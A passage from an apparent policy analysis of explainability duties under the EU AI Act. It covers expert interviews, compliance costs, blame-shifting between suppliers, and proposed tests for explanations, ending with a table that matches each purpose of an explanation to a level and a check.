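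Dhaini and colleagues found support for the layered view in interviews with eight legal, compliance and technical experts between December 2024 and March 2025. Most agreed that explanations have to suit the user and the field. They also complained that the AI Act doesn't make clear what counts as compliance and that few companies have the skills to use explanation tools properly. Their suggestions included separate rules for each sector and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where a company can test a way of complying.

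The researchers contacted 50 people and only eight took part, so those eight may have been unusually interested in the subject. All were based in Europe, and all but one worked in the private sector. The interviews are decent evidence of what troubles practitioners, but they can't show whether separate explanations lead to better decisions. The experiments on loan officers' and applicants' tasks are more relevant to that question, and they suggest that an explanation can suit its audience without helping much.

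### Three levels of paperwork

Applying the layered view could be expensive. Punzi and colleagues' checklist for recruitment systems has about 60 questions on risk management alone, and it also covers six more articles of the Act. A large bank can assign a team to this, but a small software company may have nobody suitable. Shared records would reduce the cost, because a log of the intermediate figures helps the applicant, the auditor and the engineer. Using a simpler model would reduce it further.

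Spreading duties over several companies could also leave nobody to answer for the result. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues describe a "nobody's fault" environment, where a company blames its supplier and the supplier replies that the company integrated the product badly. The person harmed goes from one support desk to another. A layered law could make this worse because each company could point to the duty it had fulfilled. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the bank to answer the applicant by a fixed date, whatever its suppliers do. If the bank still couldn't explain the score, they could require it to reassess the application without the score.

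The most worrying possibility is that every company complies and still nobody understands the decision. In the loan example, the language model's developer could supply its standard documentation, the software company its instructions, and the bank a letter citing existing debt. All three might satisfy the law even though the bank refused the applicant because of a debt she doesn't have. Several experts whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed feared this kind of superficial compliance.

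When duties are vague, one level's duty is likely to be met without the others. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), which draws on work at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck, reports that participants struggled to tell whether a system met its explainability requirements. They often discussed whether the wording was clear but neglected whether the explanation helped anyone understand or decide something. They had no measurable criteria for success and no legal experts to interpret the law.

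A regulator can improve explainability requirements by attaching a test to each duty. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging an explanation partly by how much it changes people's performance on a defined task. For a loan officer, the task might be deciding which scores to overrule.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes a check that a company could run before disclosing a feature attribution. The company would train several kinds of model on the same data and measure how closely their explanations of a case agree. When agreement was high, another model had an 89.2% chance of giving a similar explanation, compared with 34.1% when agreement was low. The paper suggests sending low-agreement cases to a person for review. However, the applicant needs to know why the bank's own model gave her a low score, and the other models' explanations could agree on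 a reason that played no part in that score. The check is more useful for showing when the "main reason" depends on which model the bank chose.

The table below matches each purpose of an explanation to the level that serves it best, with a test that a regulator could use.

| Purpose | Level that serves it | What it needs from the other levels | How to check the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | End-user (affected persons) | A log of the figures used, including any that a model extracted from documents | Compare letters with the logs and original documents, and test whether people notice planted errors |
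| Getting a different decision next time | End-user (affected persons) | The provider's knowledge of how the model behaves on similar cases | Make the advised change and rerun the whole system |
| Judging whether anyone should use the model for this purpose | Documentation | The deployer's reasons for its criteria, and sometimes a readable model | Have an independent reviewer examine the reasons and repeat the main tests |
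| Helping an operator decide when to overrule the system | End-user (operators) | Error rates for different kinds of case | Test operators on correct and incorrect outputs, with and without the explanation |
| Finding discrimination and other faults across many cases | Documentation | Complaints that suggest where to look, and sometimes access to internals to find the cause | Have an auditor recalculate the results from the logs and run new cases |
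| Checking whether a powerful model is safe | Internals, together with documentation | Records of training, versions and tests, but no explanations of individual decisions | Try the checks on secret cases chosen by an outsider, and report missed problems and false alarms |
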